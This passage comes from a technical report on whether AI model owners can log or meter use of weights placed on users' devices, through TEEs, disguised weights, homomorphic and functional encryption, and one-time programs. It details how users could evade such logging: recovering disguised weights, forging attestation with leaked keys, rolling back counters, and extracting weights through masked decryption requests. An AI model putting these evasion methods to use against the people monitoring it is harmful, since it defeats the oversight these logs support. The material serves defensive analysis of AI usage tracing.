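Each accuracy comes from a single run, and all the tasks were classification, so the results don't show how well a copy would generate text. Like those of Liu and colleagues, the results also depend on a public model that closely resembles the protected one. A protected model with no similar public model might be harder to recover, but neither group tested one.

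The experiments didn't include GroupCover or ShadowNet. Zhou and colleagues think GroupCover hides the columns better, but it groups vectors by similarity, so the public model may help an attacker guess which ones it mixed. ShadowNet exposes some information about its mask to the GPU.

### What better disguises cost

The last column of the table shows a new disguise that Zhou and colleagues propose, which adds two operations to the old four. One makes each exposed column a mixture of two original columns. The other mixes the rows as well, and the enclave applies a matching change to the input. Against the same attack, the average accuracy of the copies fell to 62.2 per cent, about what the attacker gets without the disguised weights. But for the smaller Qwen model on film reviews, the copy still reached 66.9 per cent, well above the 51.2 per cent the attacker could get without them.

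The researchers didn't adapt their attack to the new disguise, and they say they offer no formal guarantee. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop.

The new disguise takes about as long as the old ones. One block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak and 856 for the general form. The GPU accounted for only 5 of the 903 milliseconds, so a faster GPU would hardly help. The enclave spent 586 milliseconds applying and undoing the disguise, and moving data between the enclave and the GPU took another 312. BERT-Base has twelve such blocks, so a full pass would take almost 11 seconds. The prototype ran Python in the enclave, and a careful implementation could be much faster.

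Stronger masking also needs hardware that users don't have. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival system, measured MOSAIC in a data centre. MOSAIC's masked weights occupied about 290 GB and needed three untrusted Nvidia H200 cards, which took 479 milliseconds to process each token.

### What a leaked copy does to the log

Once a user has a working copy of the model outside the partition, the log is no longer complete, though its entries can still be accurate. The counter has no gaps, so the owner cannot tell from the log that calls are missing.

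The attack on ArrowCloak recovers a close approximation of the weights from a file on the user's disk. The user can run it before his first logged call, so the owner may get no warning. Because the user recovers the weights rather than training a model to give similar answers, his copy should keep most of the original's abilities, including on tasks he never tried.

The layers that DarkneTZ leaves unprotected only make it easier for a user to retrain a copy of the model. He still needs a computer to train on and answers from the protected model, which he can get only through the counter. The copy will be good at the tasks he trained it on but may be worse at others. This matters little for a classifier with one task but a good deal for a general-purpose language model.

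The attack of Zhou and colleagues falls between these cases. It recovers most of the structure of the weights directly, then uses answers to correct the rest. One per cent of the training data is about 670 examples for the film reviews and about 3,900 for logical inference. A user with a prepaid package of 1,000 calls could collect all the answers needed for the film reviews, and the log would look like ordinary use. An owner who watches for copying might notice a larger collection, but only after the user has the answers.

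The owner also can't repair a disguise after releasing it. He can send out a better one, but a user who kept the old file can still attack that file whenever someone publishes a method. The disguise therefore has to hold for as long as the model is worth stealing, and ArrowCloak held for about a year. Partly for this reason, *TEE-X* (2026) keeps an entire vision model inside TrustZone. An owner who needs the log only for billing may accept the risk of a partition, especially if he replaces the model often. If he needs a complete log for safety, the disguises published so far are too weak.

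## How far can the hardware be trusted when its holder is the adversary?

Keeping the whole model in a TEE avoids the weaknesses of disguised weights, but the log is then only as trustworthy as the TEE. The model's owner can trust the log only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | Who controls it | What a failure allows |
|---|---|---|
| The keys that sign attestation reports stay secret | The chip or phone maker, and the device that stores them | Ordinary software can pass for the enclave |
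| The isolation works | The chip maker designs it, and the holder decides what happens to the chip | The holder can read the weights or change the count |
| The firmware is current | The chip maker writes updates, the device maker passes them on, the user installs them | The holder can use a flaw that the maker has already fixed |
| The enclave program has no flaw | The model's owner | The holder can get past the log without breaking the hardware |

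The model's owner controls only the last of these, and chip makers leave the owner to deal with some of their hardware's weaknesses there. In April 2026, researchers reported that the operator of an Intel server could infer secrets from how a protected program used memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says software inside the TEE can prevent this if its author follows Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* classifies such side channels as known, documented and out of scope, and advises developers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

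A language model's weights are probably less exposed to this kind of observation than the cryptographic keys. Multiplying by a large matrix reads every weight in the same order, whatever the values are, so the pattern of memory use reveals little about them. But code that decrypts the weights or signs the log can leak its key if the programmer is careless, and a leaked decryption key is enough to read the weights.

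### Data centres have guards

The security of TEEs in the cloud depends heavily on the physical security of the data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company whose network relies on TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at a Google data centre. An intruder would have to get attack equipment past all of these, install it on a running server and retrieve the results without anyone noticing. The essay concludes that only this protection prevents someone with about $1,000 of equipment from extracting the server's attestation keys.

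A user at home faces none of these obstacles, and he can ruin a few devices while learning and buy more.

The two main makers of server processors do not promise protection against such a person. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a response to a 2025 attack on server memory, states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP" and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel calls two similar attacks "outside the scope of the boundary of protection" of its memory encryption and adds: "Relying parties should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting."

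Here the relying party is the model's owner, and a device in the adversary's home has no physical protection. These statements describe server products, so they don't show what a phone can withstand. They do mean that if Intel or AMD brought the same technology to home computers unchanged, it would come with no promise of protection against the computer's holder, who is the most likely attacker.

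AMD sometimes fixes problems that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and "falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model", but AMD released firmware against it in December 2025.

### The record since 2018

The best-known break of a TEE on home computers is Foreshadow, which researchers disclosed in August 2018. It defeated SGX with software alone and exposed the keys that sign attestation reports. In 2020 another attack, SGAxe, also extracted SGX attestation keys. Intel issued updates after each attack.

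The attacks of 2025 placed small circuit boards between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM board for less than 50 euros. KU Leuven says the weakness is in the hardware architecture and isn't easy to fix. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap cost less than $1,000 and extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes. TEE.fail extended the WireTap attack to newer memory, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of its Xeon server processors as affected.

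Attacks continued to advance in 2026. Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, needs no equipment or physical access. It let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports on AMD's EPYC servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) followed in September with *DDRop*. They put the cost of parts at $159, excluding labour and development, and published the designs.

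| Finding | Chips | Equipment | What it gave the attacker | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Intel, including home PCs | None | Attestation keys | Updates |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers | Under €50 | Protected memory | Outside scope (Intel) |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel servers | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Outside scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers | About $1,000 | Encrypted data; forged attestation on Intel | Outside scope |
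| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD servers | None | Protected memory, forged attestation | Firmware updates |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel and AMD servers | $159 in parts | Forged attestation on Intel, less on AMD | Outside scope |

All the 2025 and 2026 results in this table are for server chips. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday laptops and phones needn't worry about DDRop. But they are addressing people who fear for their own data, and most laptops have no comparable TEE to attack. The attack boards also need a removable memory module, so they wouldn't fit the many phones whose memory is stacked on the processor.

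The server attacks still bear on the design of any future home TEE, because they exploit a trade-off between memory size and protection. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that server TEEs leave out a guarantee called freshness to cover a large memory. The processor can decrypt the data it reads but can't tell whether the data is the latest version. The original SGX on home computers did check freshness, but only for a region of memory far too small for a language model. A home TEE large enough for one might well make the same compromise. Without freshness, an attacker could return even a counter that the enclave keeps only in memory to an earlier value.

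The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. But so far the people with physical access to these servers have mostly been cloud companies' staff, who have little reason to attack them. Putting a valuable model on user devices would give physical access to millions of people, some of whom would have more reason to attack.

### Weak points on phones

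Some attacks on a phone's TEE need no special equipment. In 2022, researchers at Tel Aviv University described flaws in the software that protects cryptographic keys in the TEE of Samsung's Galaxy phones. An attacker who already controlled Android could extract keys that the hardware was supposed to protect. The researchers estimated that about 100 million phones had shipped with the flaws, which Samsung had patched in 2021.

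Attestation keys for Android phones have also leaked, and people who modify their phones share these keys online to make modified phones appear unmodified. Google publishes a list of revoked keys that anyone verifying an attestation can check.

A leaked key of this kind would defeat the single-use keys that a model's owner might issue to meter calls. A user could create a key in software with no usage limit, then use the leaked key to certify that the hardware limits it.

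### One spoiled log or a free model

Tampering with a device's counter corrupts only the attacker's own log. Extracting the weights and publishing them is more serious because anyone can then run the model untraced.

Forging an attestation gives an attacker the weights, just as extracting them would. With a stolen attestation key, the attacker can sign a report for a key pair made in ordinary software instead of in an enclave. The owner checks the report, finds nothing wrong and encrypts the weights to the attacker's key.

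In a demonstration, the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the network gave them the secret seed that all its members share.

The risk of a leak therefore grows with the number of devices. If each of N holders independently has a chance q of extracting and publishing the weights, the chance that at least one does so is

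P = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose one holder in 100,000 would succeed in extracting the model. The chance of a leak is then about 10 per cent with 10,000 devices, 63 per cent with 100,000, and above 99.99 per cent with a million. If the same people reset their counters instead, the owner of a model on a million devices would lose only about ten logs. A TEE that is good enough for billing can therefore be far too weak to stop a popular model from leaking.

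The attacker can also choose which type of device to attack. If the owner releases the same weights to phones, home computers and customers' servers, a forged attestation report from any of them is enough to obtain the weights. In that case, the findings about servers matter even to someone who cares only about phones, and an owner who wants to keep the weights secret should accept as few types of hardware as possible.

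### Revoking keys and refusing old firmware

An owner who learns that an attestation key has leaked can refuse all reports signed with it. That stops further releases of the weights to whoever has the key, but it can't recall weights already released. A careful attacker wouldn't publish the key, so the owner might never learn of the leak. An enclave that works offline also won't receive a revocation until it next connects, which is another reason to keep leases short.

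Privacy protections make it harder to revoke one device without affecting others. Older Android phones share an attestation key with their production batch, typically 100,000 phones, so that the key can't identify a single user. Revoking the key because of one dishonest user shuts out everyone else in the batch. Newer phones each make their own keys, which Google's servers certify for a short time, so Google can shut out one phone by not renewing its certificates. The group signatures on SGX cause a similar problem to the shared keys, because they hide which chip signed and therefore which chip has been broken.

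Refusing old firmware works well against flaws that an update can fix. An attestation report includes the firmware version, so the owner can withhold the model's key until the user has updated. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process of this kind, in which Intel issues new signed components after a flaw and everyone concerned has to install them before attestation can show who is up to date. The user has to install the update, but has a reason to if the model won't run otherwise. The policy shuts out people with older phones whose makers no longer provide updates.

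A firmware version check fails when the attacker can lie about the version. AMD tried to prevent this by giving each server chip a different signing key for each firmware version, so that a chip with old firmware couldn't sign as if it were current. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the root secret behind these keys from EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. Whoever has that secret can derive the key for any version. TEE.fail had a similar result on Intel, producing forged reports that passed at the highest trust level, "UpToDate".

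Checking a version number doesn't help against a flaw in the hardware itself. A simple software patch for DDRop isn't feasible, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel says a stronger memory-integrity mode on recent server processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could forge attestation on Intel servers even with that mode on.

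### Separate keys, retired models and tougher chips

Separate encryption keys for each device limit the damage when one key leaks, but they do little once someone has decrypted the weights, because every device holds the same weights. The model's owner can instead give each device slightly different weights, so that a published copy can be traced to the device it came from. This may deter customers whose identity is known, but it can identify the source only after a leak, and several customers could compare their copies to find and remove the differences.

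Tracing a copy also requires knowing which device received it, and attestation identifies programs better than it identifies machines. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, whose team tested seven ways of binding attestation to a connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. A model owner who relied on such a connection could send weights meant for one customer's device to someone else's compromised one, and later blame the wrong customer.

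Intel has proposed that whoever runs a server should sign a statement that it is in their custody. A cloud company could then vouch that the server is in its guarded building, and a factory reset would give the server a new identity and invalidate old statements. This is a sensible fix for the cloud, though the tools weren't available when the Ritual engineer described it. It doesn't help on a private device, because the person with custody is the one the model's owner distrusts.

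An owner can also retire compromised hardware or a leaked model. Phala, which runs a network of TEEs, announced a move away from SGX after WireTap, though it said the attack had not affected its current cloud service. The owner of a model could stop issuing keys to one type of phone, or replace a leaked model with a better version and count on users to switch. Replacing the model can protect revenue, since an old model loses value quickly. It does much less for safety, because the leaked version can still do as much harm as before.

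Better hardware would help more than any of these policies. AMD has announced specialist chips with a second layer of silicon that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, samples are due in the second half of 2027, for buyers such as defence and financial firms. The article also reports AMD's caution that tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof. Nothing suggests such protection will reach home computers soon.

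### Treacherous computing

Some people object to the whole approach, however well it works. In the early 2000s, when computer makers began promoting security chips as "trusted computing", the free-software activist Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing". The hardware holds keys that the buyer can't read, and other companies can use it to enforce their rules on the buyer's machine, for example by keeping a log that the user can't switch off.

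The cryptographer Ross Anderson was more worried about the power such hardware confers. He argued that it leaves a file under its creator's control, even on someone else's computer, and gives enormous influence to whoever runs the system of keys and certificates. Customers have already lost music and films they had paid for when a vendor shut down its licence servers. A firm that builds its work around a metered model could lose access to it in the same way, or the model's owner could raise the price or ban the firm's line of business from using it.

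Some critics proposed a compromise called owner override, which would let a person at the machine make it attest to whatever they chose. This would return control to the buyer but also let them forge the reports that the model's owner relies on. An override would defeat tracing, so anyone who wants a complete log has to defend hardware that its holder can't override.

One defence is that the user can inspect the enclave program before running it, as in *MLCapsule*. This is an advantage over most commercial software, but it works only if the published source code compiles to exactly the program that the hardware measures. Google publishes the compiled firmware for its confidential machines but not the source, so that firmware doesn't meet this standard. The user also can't inspect the weights, and the program may change with the next mandatory update.

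Defenders can also point out that the realistic alternative is often a model on the company's servers, which receive every prompt in full. A metered model on the user's device can process medical notes or legal drafts without sending them anywhere. Even with a log, the TEE gives users more privacy than an API, though less than an open model run locally.

The last reply is that nobody has to use such a model. The TEE restricts only the programs inside it, and the user can run anything on the rest of the machine. This reply is persuasive as long as good unmetered models exist. It would be much weaker if a government required logging for every capable model, because the user could then refuse logging only by giving up capable models.

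## Can encrypted computation make every result pass through the owner?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets someone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it. If a model's owner encrypts the weights this way, a user can run the model on any hardware, even hardware he has taken apart, but he needs the owner to decrypt each answer, so the owner's record of decryption requests serves as the log.

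Cheng and colleagues include this scheme among their constructions for OML and call it perfectly secure, but that holds only if the user is honest about what they ask the owner to decrypt. The scheme is also about ten thousand times too slow for language models.

### The owner keeps the key

The owner generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a secret key, which he keeps. He rewrites the model as a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, replacing functions such as exponentials with polynomials that approximate them. He then encrypts every weight with the public key and publishes the encrypted weights, the sequence of operations and the public key.

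The user encrypts the input with the public key, carries out the operations on the encrypted input and gets an encrypted answer. The user then sends this answer to the owner with a permission token for the input. The owner checks the token, logs the request, decrypts the answer and sends it back.

This avoids several problems of counting calls in a TEE. The log is on the owner's server, so the user can't roll it back or withhold it. A user who runs the same prompt twice needs two decryptions, so the owner sees both runs even though the token covers only the input. A stolen secret key would expose the weights, but the owner can guard that key on his own premises instead of on users' devices.

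The main drawbacks are that the model works only with a connection and that the owner can read every answer. In a variant that Cheng and colleagues describe in an appendix, the owner also encrypts each input and so sees the prompt too. They suggest putting that step in a TEE on the owner's side. Without a TEE there, the user has no more privacy than with an API and also has to supply the computer.

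### A weighted sum with small numbers

The Paillier cryptosystem, from 1999, is simpler than FHE because it can only add encrypted numbers. Multiplying two Paillier ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of the numbers inside them. That is enough to compute a weighted sum, the basic operation of a neural network.

Suppose the public key is n = 15. All arithmetic on ciphertexts is modulo n² = 225, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 225. To encrypt a number m, the owner picks a random r and computes

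Enc(m) = (1 + 15m) · r¹⁵ mod 225.

The model has two weights, 3 and 2. The owner encrypts the first with r = 2 and the second with r = 7, then publishes the ciphertexts, 53 and 58.

The user's input is (2, 1), so the answer should be 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. He knows his own input and doesn't need to encrypt it. He uses the first ciphertext twice and the second once:

53² × 58 mod 225 = 22.

The user can't read 22, so he sends it to the owner, who knows that 15 = 3 × 5 and can derive the secret exponent 4 from these factors. The owner computes 22⁴ mod 225 = 31, subtracts 1, divides by 15 to get 2, and multiplies by 4 to get 8. A real key has more than 600 digits, so the user can't find its factors.

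In every layer of a language model after the first, the user has to multiply encrypted results by encrypted weights, which FHE can do but Paillier can't.

### A masked answer looks like a masked weight

The user can hide the answer from the owner by adding a random number to it before he sends it. Suppose he picks 5 and encrypts it with the public key, which gives 49. He multiplies his encrypted result, 22, by 49 and sends 22 × 49 mod 225 = 178. The owner decrypts 178 to 13, and the user subtracts 5 to get 8. Because the sums wrap around at 15, the random number makes every decrypted value equally likely, so the owner learns nothing about the answer.

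The user can do the same to a weight. He multiplies the published ciphertext 53 by 49, an encryption of 5, and sends the result, 122. The owner decrypts it to 8, which is a plausible answer, and the log shows one ordinary request. The user then subtracts 5 to get 3, the first weight.

A real FHE ciphertext can reveal much more at once. Language-model systems mostly use an FHE scheme called CKKS, which packs many numbers into each ciphertext. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating text under encryption, uses settings that fit 32,768 numbers into a ciphertext, so a model with 8 billion weights fits into about 244,000 ciphertexts. If the owner decrypts one ciphertext per token and returns everything in it, a user could obtain the whole model with the number of requests needed to generate 490 answers of 500 tokens each. The user could also pack tokens from thousands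 of separate answers into one ciphertext, and the owner would log a single request.

One remedy is to accept only ciphertexts that hold a single number. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses an operation that extracts one number from a packed ciphertext into its own small ciphertext. If the owner decrypted only these and rounded the result to the size of a token number, copying the weights would take billions of requests.

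Before returning a result, the owner also has to add enough random noise to hide his secret key, because exact results can expose it. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁), and decryption computes c₀ + c₁ · s, where s is the key. If the user gets the exact value, s is the only unknown in the equation, and the user can usually solve for it. This doesn't matter in most uses of FHE, because the person who decrypts the result keeps it, but here the owner gives it to a user he distrusts.

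### Proving that the ciphertext is an answer

These limits slow theft, but they don't show that a masked ciphertext is an answer from the model. To show that, the user would need to attach a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext is the result of running the published encrypted model on the input in the permission token, plus a mask the user knows. The owner could then decrypt the ciphertext without learning the input or the answer. Cheng and colleagues list a proof of usage as optional, but if users can mask their results, the scheme isn't secure without one.

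The proof would take a great deal of computation to produce. Producing a proof usually takes far longer than the computation it covers, and this one has to cover the encrypted computation, in which a single multiplication involves polynomials with 65,536 coefficients. Cryptographers have worked on verifying outsourced computation since at least 2010, and *DataSeal* (2024) addresses the case where the data are encrypted. But the recent systems that run language models under FHE are built on the assumption that whoever does the computing follows the protocol. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) states that FHE doesn't by itself guarantee a correct computation, and leaves dishonest servers out of scope. A tracing scheme can't make that assumption, because the user does the computing and may be the person the log is meant to catch.

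Spot checks would take less computation. With every request, the user could send hashes that commit him to his input and his mask. Before decrypting, the owner would pick 1 per cent of requests at random and ask the user to reveal both. The owner could then run the readable model on the input, which takes a fraction of a second, and compare the results. A user who sent 500 false requests would have a 0.7 per cent chance of going undetected. However, the owner would read 1 per cent of honest users' prompts, and a user who cheated only once would probably get away with it.

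### One request for every token

If the owner has to decrypt every token before the user can compute the next one, a 500-token answer takes 500 round trips. At 50 milliseconds each, the round trips alone add 25 seconds.

Uploading the ciphertexts can take longer than that. A packed ciphertext takes up about 0.87 MB, even after the user has shrunk it as far as Cachemir's settings allow. At an upload speed of 20 megabits a second, each one takes 0.35 seconds, and 500 take almost three minutes. With ROSETTA's settings, a ciphertext that holds one number takes up only about 7 kB, which is another reason for the owner to insist on single-number ciphertexts.

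The user could avoid the round trips by choosing each token under encryption and feeding it back into the model without reading it. The owner would decrypt the whole answer at the end, and the log would have one entry per call. To choose the most likely token, the user must find the largest of 128,256 encrypted scores, one for each token in Llama 3's vocabulary. *MOAI* (2026) reports that this step takes 2.5 seconds on a GPU. For 500 tokens, it would take about 21 minutes and save 25 seconds of waiting for the network.

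Small errors are a further difficulty, because CKKS computes only approximately and a slightly wrong token number can stand for an unrelated word. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) addresses this by reordering the vocabulary. The user also can't see when the model has finished, so he has to fix the answer's length in advance, and any unused part wastes computation. Decrypting in blocks is a compromise. With 50 tokens per block, a 500-token answer needs ten round trips, which take half a second in total.

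Models that give a single result, such as image classifiers, don't have this problem. They need one decryption per call.

### The speed of encrypted language models

Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown from FHE at 10³ to 10⁵ times. The latest results are still in that range. The table shows published times for Llama-3-8B. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) present the Themis system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*.

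| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cachemir | Generate one token | One A100 | 1.6 minutes |
| Cachemir, as rebuilt for the ROSETTA study | Generate one token | One A100 | 8.2 minutes |
| ROSETTA | Generate one token | One A100 | 5.2 minutes |
| Themis | Process a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 6.1 minutes |
| Cerium | Process a 128-token prompt | One B200 | 4.0 minutes |
| Cerium | Process a 128-token prompt | Eight B200s | 43 seconds |

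All of this hardware is Nvidia data-centre cards. An unencrypted model processes the same prompt on one B200 in 0.02 seconds, so Cerium is about 12,000 times slower on that card.

The two figures for Cachemir differ by a factor of five, although both come from an A100 and some of the same researchers worked on both papers. Each figure is a sum of separately timed parts of the computation, not the measured time of a complete run. Even at the lower figure, a 500-token answer takes more than 13 hours. To generate five tokens a second, Cachemir would have to be about 500 times faster, and ROSETTA about 1,500 times faster.

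Much of the time goes into bootstrapping. A ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row, and bootstrapping refreshes it so that the computation can continue. Cerium does this 5,890 times for one prompt. Accuracy is less of a problem. In ROSETTA, encryption raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 1.6 per cent.

Encrypted inference is much slower without a data-centre GPU. On a server with 48 processor threads and 384 GB of memory, ROSETTA needed 2.3 hours per token, so a 500-token answer would take almost seven weeks. Small models are still too slow. GPT-2 Base, which is tiny by current standards, took 1.3 minutes per token on the A100.

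FHE is much closer to practical for small classifiers. Cerium ran ResNet-20, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, in 0.46 seconds on one B200. The unencrypted model took 2 milliseconds and had the same accuracy.

### Those times are for readable weights

In every system in the table, the computer that runs the model has the weights in readable form, and only the user's input is encrypted. These systems are for customers who want to hide their prompts from a cloud company. Fan and colleagues say explicitly that they don't protect the weights. For tracing, the published times are too optimistic, because the user does the computing and the weights must therefore be encrypted.

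Encrypting the weights turns most multiplications of an encrypted number by a readable one into multiplications of two encrypted numbers. According to *Fully Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning as a Service* (2021), this increases the time about tenfold. That estimate is old and comes from work on training, and it may be too high for a whole language model. In Cachemir, multiplying by the weights takes only about 0.7 of the 3.0 seconds that each layer needs on the GPU. If only that part took ten times as long, the total would roughly triple, and a 500-token answer would take about 41 hours. If everything took ten times as long, the answer would take five and a half days.

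Encrypting the weights would also increase memory use. In the form Cachemir computes with, the weights of Llama-3-8B already occupy hundreds of gigabytes, compared with 8 GB at one byte per weight. Encryption would at least double that, because a ciphertext consists of two polynomials where an unencrypted value needs one. A full-size ciphertext with Cerium's settings is about 24 MB. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama-3-8B would need 112 TB in their system, and they shrink the weights about a hundredfold by exploiting repeated patterns. Encrypted weights look random and lack these patterns. The user would also have to download the auxiliary keys, typically 10 to 50 GB.

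FHE is improving quickly. Themis is 4.5 times as fast as an earlier design on the same card, and *TurboFHE* (2026) automates spreading a model over several GPUs. But none of this work targets encrypted weights, and it all relies on hardware that few users own.

### Encrypting a single layer

An owner might try to save time by encrypting one layer and publishing the rest. The user would run the unencrypted layers normally, compute the encrypted one under FHE and ask the owner to decrypt its output. Cheng and colleagues suggest a hybrid of this kind, in which cryptography or a TEE protects a small core of the model. Computing one layer under FHE is fast enough. Cachemir multiplies an encrypted vector by an unencrypted 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in 0.6 seconds on a server processor, and multiplying an unencrypted vector by an encrypted matrix takes a similar amount of work.

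However, the user knows the layer's inputs and receives its outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of 4,096 known inputs, so each request gives him one equation for every column of the matrix. After 4,096 requests with sufficiently different inputs, he can solve for all the nearly 17 million weights with basic algebra. At one request per token, that takes about eight answers of 500 tokens. He then has the whole model and can run it without further decryptions.

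The added noise would make the copy less exact. The owner could also make the attack much harder by encrypting the last layer and returning only the chosen token instead of all the scores, but the user would then have to find the largest score under encryption or let the owner see the scores. The full scheme is safer because nobody decrypts anything between the first layer and the last.

### Functional encryption

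In functional encryption, a decryption key is tied to one function f. Using it on an encryption of x reveals f(x) and nothing else about x. Cheng and colleagues propose making f the model M. The owner keeps the encryption key secret and publishes the decryption key as the model file. For each call, the user sends x to the owner, who logs it, encrypts it and sends back the ciphertext. The user decrypts the ciphertext on their own device to get M(x).

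The traced step is now at the start of the call. The owner never sees the answer, and he never decrypts anything for the user, so nobody can trick him into decrypting a weight. The user doesn't need to prove that he computed correctly, because he can get only M(x) from the ciphertext. But the owner sees every prompt unless he encrypts it inside a TEE whose contents he can't read.

When a model generates text and M(x) is the next token, or the scores for all possible next tokens, the user has to add each chosen token to the input and ask the owner to encrypt the longer text. A 500-token answer again takes 500 requests, unless the function outputs the whole answer.

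Ordinary functional encryption also doesn't necessarily hide the function f, which here contains the weights. It hides x, which the user wrote himself. The owner needs a stronger kind, called function-hiding, in which the decryption key reveals nothing about f beyond its results.

Practical schemes of this kind exist for weighted sums, but users can work out the weights from the results. In the example with weights 3 and 2, a user who enters (1, 0) gets 3, the first weight. To prevent this, the key would have to cover all the layers at once and reveal only the final result.

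Functional encryption is much harder than FHE. In FHE, the owner keeps the secret key, so the user can't read anything by himself. Functional encryption requires the user's device to produce a readable answer while keeping every intermediate value hidden from him. Cryptographers have constructions that do this for any function, but only in theory. Cheng and colleagues conclude that functional encryption handles only a very small set of functions and "doesn't scale at all".

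## Can software alone limit or log its own use?

A program can't reliably count its own runs if the user can copy it. Without a hardware counter, any program is vulnerable to the same rollback attack as an enclave's sealed file. The user restores a copy from before the first run, which resets the program's counter, its log and anything else it might check. Scrambling the program doesn't help, because the user can copy a file without understanding it. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) therefore concludes that no assumption about hard mathematical problems is enough to limit the runs without something more, such as secure hardware or interaction.

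A virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer in software, makes the attack easier. The user can save the machine's state just before the program reads a prompt and resume from that point with as many different prompts as he likes.

Online authorisation fails in software because the user can remove the check. Copying alone doesn't defeat it, since the owner's records aren't on the user's disk. The user can reuse an old permission token, but if the token also fixes the model's random choices, he only gets the same answer again.

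### A program that runs once

To limit runs offline, the owner needs some hardware. In *One-Time Programs*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) asked how simple that hardware could be and proposed a memory token that holds two keys. The token releases whichever key the user requests and never releases the other. It does no arithmetic. It has one bit that marks it as used, which the user must not be able to reset. It never reads the other key, so even someone who could observe everything the token reads would learn nothing about that key. An enclave is much more exposed because it handles all its secrets during every run.

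The rest of the program is an ordinary file that contains a garbled circuit, based on work by Andrew Yao in the 1980s. To make it, the owner writes the program as a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, and encrypts every gate.

Take a model with two yes-or-no inputs that answers 1 only if both are 1, which needs a single gate. The owner picks random keys A₀ and A₁ for the first input and B₀ and B₁ for the second. He then encrypts each possible answer under two keys:

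| Input | Keys that open the row | Answer inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | A₀ and B₀ | 0 |
| 0, 1 | A₀ and B₁ | 0 |
| 1, 0 | A₁ and B₀ | 0 |
| 1, 1 | A₁ and B₁ | 1 |

He shuffles the four encrypted answers and sends them with two tokens, one holding A₀ and A₁ and the other holding B₀ and B₁. A user who wants the answer for (1, 0) takes A₁ from the first token and B₀ from the second. These keys decrypt one row, which contains 0. To try (1, 1), the user would also need B₁, but the second token now returns only an error. Copying the encrypted rows doesn't get around this, because the user can't copy the tokens.

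In a larger circuit, most rows contain a key for the next gate instead of an answer, so the user can evaluate the circuit without learning the intermediate bits. A program with n input bits needs n tokens.

Goldwasser and colleagues found a gap in the security proof for this simple version. The usual proof for garbled circuits assumes that the user chooses his whole input before he sees the circuit. Here he can look at the circuit, use a few tokens and then decide on the remaining bits. They fix this by having each token also release a random bit, whichever key the user picks. Combined, these bits mask the circuit's output, so the user can't read it until he has used every token and so fixed his whole input.

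One-time programs limit use without logging it. The owner knows the maximum number of calls from the number of programs he has sold, but he doesn't learn when the user makes a call or what it contains. Goldwasser and colleagues count this as a benefit to the user's privacy. One-time programs suit prepaid billing but give the owner no record of calls to check for misuse.

### The size of one token

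To make k calls, a user needs k separate garbled circuits and k sets of memory tokens. The owner can't reuse a circuit with fresh memory tokens, because the user could then collect both keys for some input bits and run the circuit on combinations beyond the k calls he was allowed. A circuit also has no loops, so the file grows with the program's running time. A language model that uses every weight once per token of text needs new gates for each use.

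The published size per gate allows a rough estimate for a model with 7 billion weights. In Rosulek and Roy's scheme from *Three Halves Make a Whole?*, an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, takes up no space. An AND gate, like the one in the example, takes up 1.5κ + 5 bits, where κ is the key length in bits. With the usual 128-bit keys, that is 197 bits.

The number of AND gates per weight is a back-of-the-envelope figure. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 AND gates to combine every pair of bits and about 56 to add up the results. Adding the product to a 32-bit running total takes about 32 more, which makes roughly 150. The size for one token is then

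7 × 10⁹ weights × 150 gates × 197 bits ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴ bits,

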